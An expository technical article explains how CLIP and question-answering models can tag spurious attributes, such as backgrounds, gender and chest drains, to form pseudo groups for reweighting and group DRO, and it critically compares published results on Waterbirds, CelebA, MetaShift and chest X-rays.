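# Using CLIP to label spurious attributes for group-robust training

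## Spurious attributes, groups and the labels that are missing

An image classifier learns from whatever in its training images predicts the label, even if it isn't part of the object the label names. If nearly every photograph of a duck also shows water, the classifier may learn to rely on the water. Machine-learning researchers call such a property a spurious attribute because it is correlated with the class in the training data but does not define it. A classifier that relies on a spurious attribute does well on images where the attribute and the class appear together but fails on images where they don't, such as a photograph of a duck on a lawn.

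Some training methods repair much of this failure, but the standard ones need a label for the spurious attribute of every training image, and most datasets do not include these labels. A vision-language model, a network that scores how well a sentence fits an image, can supply the missing labels. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

### Waterbirds

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to provoke this failure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) gives the details. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show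 bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

The class label here is the kind of bird, and the spurious attribute is the background. A group is the set of images with the same class label and attribute value, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the size of each group in the training set, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the same four numbers.

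| Group | Training images | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% |

The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which break the usual pairing of class and attribute. Papers report the same counts for these groups but slightly different counts for the two large groups. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives 3,486 and 1,069 for the large groups.

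A classifier that labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water, regardless of the bird, would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and wrong on all 240 minority images. Real networks show the same bias less strongly. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way, its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any single group, was 60.0%.

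The average looks high partly because of how people compute it. The Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, which gives the minority groups enough images for a decent estimate. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) explains that the usual practice is then to average the four group accuracies, weighting each by the group's share of the training set. Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2%, so a classifier that misses 40% of them loses less than half a percentage point. The background-only classifier would still score 95% by this measure, although it would get exactly half of the test images wrong. Roder and Schweighofer instead count every test image equally, and their conventionally trained network has 93.6% average accuracy and 74.9% worst-group accuracy. Average accuracies on Waterbirds are therefore comparable only between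 papers that use the same weighting, whereas worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weighting.

The same two researchers also trained a network without the 240 minority images, and worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. These few images therefore matter a great deal, and the obvious remedy is to give them more influence on training.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training images $x_i$ with class labels $y_i$:

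$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Training weights every image equally, so landbirds on land account for 73% of the weight in the training loss. However, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and still did poorly on new ones. A large network can fit 56 images individually without learning what they have in common.

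Inverse-size reweighting, the simplest correction, multiplies each image's loss by $n/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in its group. On Waterbirds the weight is about 1.4 for a landbird on land and about 86 for a waterbird on land, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Each group then contributes a quarter of the total weight. Sagawa and colleagues got the same effect by sampling each group with equal probability, which shows the rare images to the network repeatedly.

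Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, changes the objective itself. Instead of an average it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of image $i$. The maximum is awkward to optimise directly because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a non-negative weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one, and alternate between two updates. One update multiplies each $q_g$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The other takes a gradient step on the network, with each image's gradient scaled by the weight of its group. A group with high loss gains weight until its loss drops, and the weight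 then moves to other groups. This gradual shift proved more stable than an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at every step. The method adds less than 5% to the running time.

Reweighting sets its weights from the group sizes before training, while group DRO adjusts them during training based on each group's loss. The difference can matter because small groups are not always hard to learn. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with reweighting, 66.4% with ERM and 77.7% with group DRO.

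Group DRO stops helping once a network fits the whole training set, because the loss is then near zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with default settings reached only 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. They improved this with regularization, meaning anything that stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. A much stronger penalty on large parameters raised the accuracy to 84.6%, and an extra allowance for small groups, which are easier to overfit, raised it to 90.5%.

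With all three methods tuned over the same range of penalties and stopping times, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% for ERM to 95.1% and 93.5% respectively. Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points over ERM and group DRO raised it by 28, which suggests that on this dataset knowing the groups matters more than the choice between the two methods.

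### CelebA and MetaShift

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with a very regular pattern. Two other datasets that recur in work on tagging with CLIP have less regular patterns.

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces with 162,770 training images. In the usual set-up, the class is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Holstege and colleagues report the following counts.

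| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Dark hair | 66,874 | 71,629 |
| Blond hair | 1,387 | 22,880 |

In CelebA, 94% of blond people are women, while dark-haired people divide almost evenly between men and women. A classifier that used only gender, calling every woman blond and every man dark-haired, would be right just 55% of the time, so the shortcut is subtler than in Waterbirds. Only 2% of the men are blond, against 24% of the women, so a male face is strong evidence against "blond". Relying on this evidence leads to errors on the 1,387 blond men, who make up under 1% of the training set. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8% for ERM, 83.3% for reweighting and 88.9% for group DRO.

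Each CelebA image is annotated with dozens of attributes (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*). The dataset doesn't specify which attribute is the class and which is spurious, so a researcher can just as well train a gender classifier and treat hair colour as the spurious attribute. The four groups still contain the same images, and blond men are still the smallest group, but now gender is the known label and hair colour is the missing one. This makes CelebA useful for testing a tagger on several attributes without collecting new images. The code that Sagawa and colleagues released includes scripts for choosing a different spurious attribute.

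In the version of MetaShift that Jiang and colleagues use, the task is to tell cats from dogs. Most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, so the minority groups are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. The harm from this correlation seems to depend on the model. Jiang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on image features from each of two versions of CLIP. With the larger version, worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 8 points below the average, compared with 32 points on Waterbirds and 66 on CelebA. With the smaller version, the gap on MetaShift was 49 points. Because the plain classifier sometimes has only a small gap on MetaShift, the benchmark leaves less room for a remedy to produce a measurable improvement.

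### The missing label

Reweighting and group DRO both need the group $g_i$ of every training image, which consists of a class label and an attribute value. The class label is always available, because it is what the classifier learns to predict, but the attribute may not be. In Waterbirds, the researchers know the background because they pasted it in, and in CelebA, annotators had already recorded gender along with other attributes. A folder of photographs labelled only "cat" or "dog" doesn't record which ones were taken indoors.

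They could add one by hand. For CelebA that means 182,637 images, by the count that Ghosal and Li (2023) give in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, since the standard procedure uses attribute labels in the validation set too, to decide which trained network to keep. At three seconds an image the job takes about 150 hours, and it starts again for each new attribute that someone comes to suspect. (The finished classifier needs no attribute labels. It takes an image and returns a class.)

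Ghosal and Li used CLIP to label the spurious attributes, which took 12 minutes for Waterbirds and 36 for CelebA on a machine with one graphics card. They write that nobody had explored CLIP for this purpose before. With CLIP, the user names the attribute, whereas methods that infer it without text, for instance by clustering image features, don't let the user choose which attribute they find.

### How CLIP compares an image with a sentence

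CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so an image and a sentence become points in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text.

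CLIP was trained to match images with their texts. A batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts has $N^2$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real. Training pushes the embeddings of the real pairs together and those of the $N^2 - N$ false pairs apart. The loss penalises the model both for picking the wrong text for an image and for picking the wrong image for a text. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each batch contained more than a billion false pairings. They had first tried training a network to write the caption word by word, but dropped this approach because it learned far more slowly.

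Closeness in the shared space means cosine similarity. If $I(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $T(t)$ that of sentence $t$, then

$$s(x, t) = \frac{I(x)\cdot T(t)}{\lVert I(x)\rVert \, \lVert T(t)\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It ranges from −1 to 1, and it depends only on their directions, because the division removes their lengths. A higher value means a better fit.

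CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a sentence for each possible answer and picking the most similar one. Dividing the similarities by a number called the temperature and applying a softmax function turns them into probabilities. The model encodes each sentence only once, however many images it classifies. Researchers call this method zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples of the task. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object, Radford and colleagues reported 76.2% zero-shot accuracy with CLIP, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

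The sentences can describe anything in the picture and need not mention the class. For Waterbirds, Jiang and colleagues compare each image with "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water"; for CelebA, Ghosal and Li use the words for male and female. The attribute value whose sentence fits best becomes the image's tag. The tag and the true class label together place the image in a pseudo group, which replaces the real group during training. A method trained on the true attribute labels instead, as in all the reweighting and group DRO results above, is the oracle, against which the same method trained on tags is compared.

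From start to finish the procedure runs like this:

1. Name the spurious attribute and its values, and check on a few images whether CLIP can tell them apart.
2. Write one or more prompts for each value.
3. Compute the similarity of every training image to every prompt, and turn the scores into a tag or into a probability for each value (a soft tag).
4. Measure the tagging accuracy within each group, on images whose true attribute is known.
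5. Combine the tags with the class labels into pseudo groups, and work out how the tagging errors will change the training weights.
6. Retrain the classifier on the pseudo groups with reweighting or group DRO.
7. Compare its worst-group accuracy, on test images with true attribute labels, with that of ERM and the oracle.

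## Deciding whether CLIP can recognise the attribute

To label the spurious attribute in Waterbirds, CLIP only has to recognise the background, and it can do that well even where it confuses the birds. When it sorts the images into waterbirds and landbirds from text prompts, its accuracy differs widely between groups, much like that of a conventionally trained classifier, but this does not rule out using it to label backgrounds.

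In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured separately how well CLIP recognises the class and the attribute. For the class, they compared each Waterbirds image with "This is the image of a waterbird" and the same sentence about a landbird. For the attribute, which is the background, they used "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest". They also tried telling the model to ignore the attribute, and asking for class and attribute together. The table gives accuracy in percent.

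| What the prompt asks for | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 59.38 | 91.97 | 77.69 | 81.11 |
| Class, ignoring the attribute | 61.37 | 92.58 | 86.73 | 90.28 |
| Class and attribute together | 57.38 | 88.15 | 78.54 | 83.11 |
| Attribute | 90.55 | 96.33 | 95.01 | 99.15 |

The instruction to ignore the attribute raised worst-group accuracy by 2 points on Waterbirds and by 9 on CelebA. Setlur and colleagues consider the effect insubstantial, which seems fair for Waterbirds but not for CelebA. CLIP cannot follow instructions, so the extra words only shift the prompt's embedding, which can raise or lower accuracy. The appendix gives an "ignore" prompt for a text dataset but none for images, so it is unclear which words helped on CelebA. Even with the instruction, CLIP recognised the class less reliably than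 the attribute.

It is also unclear whether the CelebA figures are for hair colour or gender. Setlur and colleagues describe the class as gender and the attribute as hair colour, the reverse of the usual set-up, but their numbers fit the usual set-up better. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-like models on telling blond hair from other hair, and the best reached 89.2% in its worst group. The 95.01% reported for an older CLIP model would therefore be surprising for hair colour, but not for gender. The difference matters to anyone who wants to train a gender classifier and tag hair colour. In the same test, two smaller versions of OpenAI's CLIP had worst-group accuracies of 72.2% and 75.8%, so their hair-colour tags would be wrong for about a quarter of the images in one group.

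Class accuracy varies widely between studies. *GroupCoOp* (Kim, Oh and Kwak, 2025) also describes CLIP's zero-shot results on Waterbirds as highly biased, and reports a worst-group accuracy of 25.7% for ViT-L/14, compared with the 59.38% that Setlur and colleagues report for the same version. The prompts may differ, and so may the weights, because Setlur and colleagues used both OpenAI's models and models of the same design that other researchers trained on different data. Attribute accuracy could vary in the same way, so a published figure can't replace a test with one's own model and prompts.

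### Why the attribute can be easier than the class

Setlur and colleagues explain the gap with a simplified model of contrastive training. Every image has a class $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an attribute $c$, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. In the Waterbirds training set, $p$ is 0.95. The image itself has three parts:

$$x_r \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_r^2), \qquad x_c = c, \qquad x_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2 I)$$

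The robust feature $x_r$ stands for the bird. It depends only on the class and on noise with variance $\sigma_r^2$. The spurious feature $x_c$ stands for the background and equals the attribute exactly. The remaining part, $x_n$, is noise unrelated to either.

There are only four captions, one for each class and one for each value of the attribute, and all are equally common. An image captioned "waterbird" is a random image of a waterbird, and an image captioned "water" is a random image with a water background. The pretraining data therefore contain the same correlation as the task.

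The image encoder $\phi$ and the text encoder $\omega$ learn by minimising the spectral contrastive loss:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\big[\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\big(\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term falls as an image and its own caption become more similar. The second term rises when images and captions drawn independently have large similarities, positive or negative. CLIP uses a different loss, but this one has a closed-form solution.

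The encoders learn what a caption means only from the images that come with it. Since 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of water backgrounds have a waterbird, the captions "waterbird" and "water" come with almost the same images, so their embeddings are similar. In Theorem 4.2, where both encoders are linear and each embedding has two numbers, the two captions get identical embeddings.

The proof shows how a two-number embedding loses the difference between "waterbird" and "water". It uses a four-by-four matrix of how much the images for each pair of captions overlap: 1 for "waterbird" with itself, $p$ for "waterbird" and "water", $1-p$ for "waterbird" and "land", and 0 for "waterbird" and "landbird". The eigenvalues of this matrix are $2$, $2p$, $2(1-p)$ and $0$. The embedding keeps only the directions with the two largest eigenvalues, which are 2 and 1.9 when $p = 0.95$. All four captions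 have the same value in the first direction. The second separates "waterbird" and "water" from "landbird" and "land". The third, which distinguishes "waterbird" from "water", has an eigenvalue of only 0.1, so the embedding drops it.

On the image side, the feature that decides between two captions is

$$\phi_2(x) = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+1}}\,x_r + \cos\theta \; x_c$$

The angle $\theta$ shrinks as the noise in $x_r$ grows, which moves the weight from the bird to the background. Because the captions for class and attribute coincide, the encoders use the same weights to predict both, so even their prediction of the bird depends mostly on the background.

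Theorem 4.1 gives the worst-group error for unlimited pretraining data and a noise level $\sigma_r$ that is not too small. The error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}(-c_1\sigma_r)$ for the class and $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}(c_2\sigma_r)$ for the attribute, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Because erfc falls from 2 to 0 and equals 1 at zero, class prediction in the worst group is worse than chance and attribute prediction is better than chance. Both differences from chance grow as $\sigma_r$ increases and the bird gets harder to make out.

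### Where the explanation stops

Real CLIP models don't behave quite like this. If CLIP used a single rule for both class and attribute, it would get exactly one of them right on each image in a minority group, where the two disagree, and the two accuracies would add up to 100%. In the Waterbirds measurements by Setlur and colleagues, accuracy in every group was at least 59.38% for the bird and 90.55% for the background, so the sum was about 150% or more. CLIP evidently distinguishes "waterbird" from "water". Its embeddings have hundreds of numbers instead of two, its encoders aren't linear, and many real captions describe more than one thing in the picture.

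However, a noisy robust feature next to a clean spurious one is enough to cause the failure on the class, even without identical captions. Ordinary least squares, fitted to predict $y$ from the same data, gives $x_r$ and $x_c$ weights in the ratio $1-m^2$ to $m\sigma_r^2$, where $m = 2p-1$. With $p = 0.95$ and $\sigma_r = 1$, that ratio is 0.19 to 0.90. A waterbird on land is then classified as a waterbird only if $x_r$ exceeds 4.7. Since $x_r$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for waterbirds, this happens about once in ten thousand cases.

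This argument depends mostly on the attribute being clean. If the class were easy to see and the attribute noisy, the roles would reverse, and the best rule for the attribute would rely on the class. Tags would then be right for most images but wrong for many in the minority groups, which are the images that tagging has to find. The assumption $x_c = c$ is close to true for a lake that fills half the picture, but not for a thin tube at the edge of an X-ray.

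The other main assumption is that the pretraining data share the task's correlation. This is plausible for waterbirds and water, although Setlur and colleagues infer it from CLIP's errors without inspecting its training data. It is less plausible for a correlation found in only one dataset, such as one involving a mark that a hospital's scanner leaves on its images. The theorem also assumes that half of all captions describe the attribute. If captions on the internet rarely mention an attribute, CLIP has had little chance to connect it with words, however visible it is, and the theorem does not cover that case.

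### Whether a larger model helps

Setlur and colleagues compared three versions of CLIP on Waterbirds. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from the smallest version to the largest for the background but not for the bird. Text models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters gave a similar result on two text datasets. The gap for the bird did not shrink in *GroupCoOp* either: it was 42 points for ViT-B/32, 54 for ViT-B/16 and 62 for ViT-L/14.

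These three versions are a poor test of the effect of model size, though. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ mainly in the size of the square patches into which they divide an image. The number at the end of each name is the patch width in pixels. ViT-L/14 is a much larger network, but its patch size is different too.

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models, which allows a better comparison. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and between them were trained on 24 datasets. The test included ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, a synthetic dataset in which the class is the type of car, urban or country. Two attributes are correlated with the class in UrbanCars, the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The table shows Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if the models are in the same order on two quantities and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

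| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models also tend to have more training data and newer designs, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the network changed. On average, increasing the size raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results were erratic, with 12 gains and 13 losses.

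This supports Setlur and colleagues' view that the size of the network makes no difference, but not their view that the amount of data makes none. The quality of the data may matter too. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion images, averaged 78.7% in the worst group of UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on a web crawl of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues credit the whole difference to filtering, but the two sets of models also differ in architecture.

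These 2026 results all concern the class, but one bears indirectly on attributes. Network size correlated at 0.52 with accuracy on the UrbanCars images where background and object both match the car, but only at 0.16 where neither does. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger networks make more use of context. If so, larger networks may also be better at recognising that context, which would help a tagger. The direct evidence for this still comes from the three CLIP versions tested on Waterbirds, a single dataset with an easy attribute.

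### Attributes that a short sentence doesn't capture

Small objects are harder for CLIP to recognise than forests and lakes, which are large and often mentioned in captions. ViT-B/32 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into only 49 patches, and a distant traffic light may fill a fraction of one. ViT-B/16 uses 196 patches and ViT-L/14 uses 256. Sarridis and colleagues compared seven matched pairs of models and found that going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average. For OpenAI's CLIP, it fell from 51.2% to 29.6%. On CelebA, where a face fills the picture, the same change raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points on average. The UrbanCars test was about cars, not traffic lights, but for a small attribute it makes sense to try a model with small patches first.

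UrbanCars also has more than one attribute to label. Two classes, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups, and each image needs two tags. If each tag is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right for 81% of images. With a third attribute, all three would be right for 73%. The second object is also awkward to describe. People don't caption photographs "an urban object", so the user would need to list the objects, such as traffic lights and cows, and write a prompt for each. It seems safer to prompt for each attribute separately, since Setlur and colleagues gained little from combining class and attribute in one prompt.

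Gender poses a different problem, because a photograph shows only how a person looks. *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* refers to gender presentation and gives hairstyle and clothing as examples of what a model picks up. Labels for gender presentation may be good enough for retraining, since the classifier has only the same visual cues to misuse, but they can't support a claim about how a system treats women or men as they identify themselves. CelebA's reference labels come from annotators, so high accuracy there means that CLIP agrees with the annotators. In the CelebA task, the classifier predicts hair colour, which can also serve as a cue to gender. A tagger that takes long blond hair as a sign of a woman will make mistakes on blond men, who are the smallest group.

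Official records don't always establish a patient's sex either. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found patients with conflicting entries for sex in PadChest, a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays. The collection also has 14 patients registered as "other", who would all be labelled male or female if those were the only two prompts.

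### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a lung that has collapsed because air has escaped into the gap around it. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients already being treated, and a classifier can do well on them by detecting the drain. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a network had an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. (AUROC is the probability that a random image with the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it.) Such a classifier does worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

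Setlur and colleagues used this case to test tagging on a real problem. They took 2,400 images from ChestX-ray14 (also known as NIH-CXR14), a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They had GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that answers questions about images, tag each image for whether it showed a drain. They released the result as CXR-Drain.

The prompt is about 200 words long. It tells the model to look for any tubes and describe where they are, then explains where doctors insert a chest drain and which way they point it, upwards for air and downwards for fluid. The model must give its reasoning before it answers yes or no. The prompt also states, at the beginning and near the end, that the answer will not be used for diagnosis.

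To see whether the tags revealed a problem, Setlur and colleagues trained a pneumothorax classifier in the ordinary way on image features from MedCLIP, a CLIP-like model for medical images. Its accuracy was 76.10% on average and 51.79% in the worst of the four pseudo groups. They take this gap as evidence that GPT-4V can detect the attribute. The worst group was not the smallest, so weights based on group size alone might not help it.

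The gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because it could arise even if GPT-4V never detected a tube. Suppose GPT-4V answered "yes" whenever an X-ray looked like a severe case and "no" otherwise. The images with pneumothorax and a "no" would then be the mild cases, which are harder to diagnose, so the classifier would still do worse on them. The prompt mentions pneumothorax, which might encourage this confusion. Checking the tags against reference labels would settle the question, but Setlur and colleagues did not do this, and write that labels for the drains were not openly available. Their later figures for retrained classifiers on CXR-Drain depend on the same pseudo groups.

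Reference labels do exist for part of the collection. Cheplygina et al. (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, created drain labels for 3,709 of the collection's pneumothorax images and had a radiologist's labels for another 1,592 to compare their own against. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also used a radiologist's labels, obtained privately. If any of these labelled images are among the 2,400, they could be used to check GPT-4V's tags, but only for patients with a pneumothorax.

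For patients without one, the labels come from a network trained on the labels of Cheplygina et al. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images that had stood out in their analysis. Three were labelled "no drain" but showed a small drain in a top corner. Five hand-picked images don't give an error rate, but they show that a network trained for this one task can miss drains that a careful person finds.

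Pedersen and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on MedCLIP features, using these other drain labels to form the groups. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller difference than one might expect from the CXR-Drain result. Both results can be true, because AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks images within a group, while accuracy also depends on the threshold for a positive prediction. Still, the second result doesn't provide the independent evidence needed to support the GPT-4V tags.

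### Asking a question instead of matching a sentence

CXR-Drain shows that a question-answering model can do things CLIP cannot, such as use a definition, rule out look-alikes, and report several attributes of one image. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so most of the drain prompt would not fit, and CLIP could not follow the prompt's steps even if it did. The question-answering model also gives reasons that a person can check, such as the side of the chest where it reports a tube, but a plausible reason doesn't make the answer right.

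A question-answering model also takes more compute than CLIP, because it has to process the image and write an answer for every new question. CLIP encodes each image once and can then compare it with any number of new prompts using almost no extra compute. A bare yes or no answer doesn't provide the similarity score that CLIP's soft tags are based on.

Setlur and colleagues did check this kind of tagging on text. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, identified the attribute with 86.73% accuracy in the worst group of CivilComments, where the attribute is the religion, race or gender that a comment mentions. In MultiNLI, where the attribute is the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never", worst-group accuracy was 92.37%. A simple word search would find these words without error, so a flexible tagger is not always the best choice. GPT-4V and Llama 2 both date from 2023, and newer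 models may well do better on drains and on text, but checking this requires a sample with reliable labels.

### Using example images

Some attributes are easier to show than to describe. In Concept DRO, Yang and colleagues represent each value of the attribute with a small set of example images, called a concept set, and use these sets to tag the training images. The tagging relies on the internal features of a classifier trained by ERM on the original task, not on CLIP's features. A linear classifier learns to separate the features of the two concept sets, say land and water, and its coefficients define a direction from one concept to the other. Each training image gets a score for how closely its features point in that direction. A mixture of two Gaussians, fitted to the scores, then divides the images between the two tags.

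For Waterbirds and CelebA, the concept sets consisted of 50 images for each value, generated by the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. On Waterbirds, the pseudo groups had an average precision (the share of a pseudo group that belongs there) of 76.3% and an average recall (the share of a true group placed in the right pseudo group) of 83.9%. On CelebA, average precision was 78.0% and average recall was 78.5%. Despite these many errors, group DRO on the pseudo groups came within about one percentage point of the oracle in worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

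The method needs only a few images, but they have to be well chosen. Yang and colleagues reached 88.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with pictures of bamboo, broadleaf trees, oceans and lakes, because they knew that these were the backgrounds in the dataset. Accuracy dropped to 80.1% with pictures of bird habitats on land and water, and to 53.1% with the least specific prompts, which is below the 62.6% of plain ERM. On CelebA, it dropped from 87.9% with celebrity faces to 75.6% with pictures of men and women in general. Yang and colleagues call the method robust to the quality of the concept images, but their Waterbirds figures contradict this. A user who can't describe the attribute well enough for CLIP may also struggle to choose example images, unless the images come from the dataset itself.

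### Training a small tagger on labelled images

A third option is to keep CLIP's image encoder and drop the text. Kim and colleagues do this in GroupCoOp, a method that mainly learns a separate prompt for each group but first needs attribute tags for the training images. It splits a validation set that already has attribute labels into two parts. One part trains a single linear layer to predict the attribute from CLIP's image features, and the other sets a confidence threshold. Training images with confidence above the threshold get the predicted attribute as their tag, and the rest get a random tag.

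The threshold $\tau$ is the value that maximises the number of correct predictions above it plus the number of wrong predictions below it. Kim and colleagues replace the less confident predictions with random tags to limit the effect of wrong tags. With $\tau = 0$, every image keeps its predicted tag, and with $\tau = 1$, every tag is random. An earlier method drew the replacement tags according to how common each attribute value is within the class, but Kim and colleagues worried that these frequencies might differ between the validation and training sets. With two attribute values, about half of the random tags are wrong. This can be a serious problem in Waterbirds, where a hundred wrong tags among landbirds on land would enlarge the group of 184 landbirds on water by more than half.

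A linear layer can learn any attribute that CLIP's image features separate, even one with no good name, but it needs labels. Labelling the 19,867 images in the CelebA validation set by hand would take over 16 hours at three seconds each. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) infers groups from CLIP's features without attribute labels, but the user can't specify the attribute.

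A smaller labelled sample may be enough for a linear layer, and labelling it doesn't necessarily require an expert. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned what chest drains look like and labelled X-rays independently. They discussed disagreements and discarded images they couldn't settle, until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains. Before training a tagger on such a sample, researchers can use it to check whether a pair of CLIP prompts already recognises the attribute well enough.

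## Writing the prompts

The wording of the prompts partly decides which pseudo group each image ends up in, and researchers have not settled on a standard wording. Besides the papers on retraining, two papers on zero-shot classification offer prompts and some evidence about them. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has CLIP infer the context of an image, such as its background, and then use that context to predict the class. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) tags the background to subtract it from the image's embedding.

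| Dataset | Source | Prompts for the two values |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Setlur and colleagues | "Bird in front of water." / "Bird in front of a forest." |
| Waterbirds | Jiang and colleagues | "a photo of a bird on water" / "a photo of a bird in a forest" |
| Waterbirds | Lu and colleagues | "a photo with a water background" / "a photo with a land background" |
| Waterbirds | An and colleagues | "a photo of a" + class name + "on water" / "on land" |
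| CelebA | Lu and colleagues | "female" / "male" |
| CelebA | An and colleagues | "a photo of a celebrity with" + hair colour + "female" / "male" |

Jiang and colleagues also tagged MetaShift but did not publish their prompts for it. A pair modelled on their Waterbirds prompts would be "a photo of an animal indoors" and "a photo of an animal outdoors".

The first two Waterbirds prompt pairs look similar, but worst-group tagging accuracy with ViT-L/14 was 90.55% for Setlur and colleagues and 72.0% for Jiang and colleagues. The model weights may also have differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the prompts.

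### General words or concrete scenes

"Water" and "land" cover every Waterbirds image, but people seldom caption a photograph "land". "Forest" and "lake" are closer to ordinary captions but cover fewer scenes. The first two pairs in the table combine a general word for water with a concrete scene for land. This suits Waterbirds, where every land background is a forest, but it would work less well for ordinary bird photographs, because a gull in a car park is neither on water nor in a forest.

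Lu and colleagues compared words of different generality, but they measured accuracy on the bird, not on the background. Their method, TIE*, first tags the background. It then takes the embedding $v_a$ of the winning prompt, scaled to length one, and subtracts a multiple of it from the image embedding $h$:

$$h' = h - \lambda_a v_a$$

The multiplier $\lambda_a$ is the average of $h^\top v_a$ over the images with that tag. CLIP then compares $h'$ with the prompts for the two kinds of bird. The background prompts therefore affect the result through both the tag and the direction that the method subtracts.

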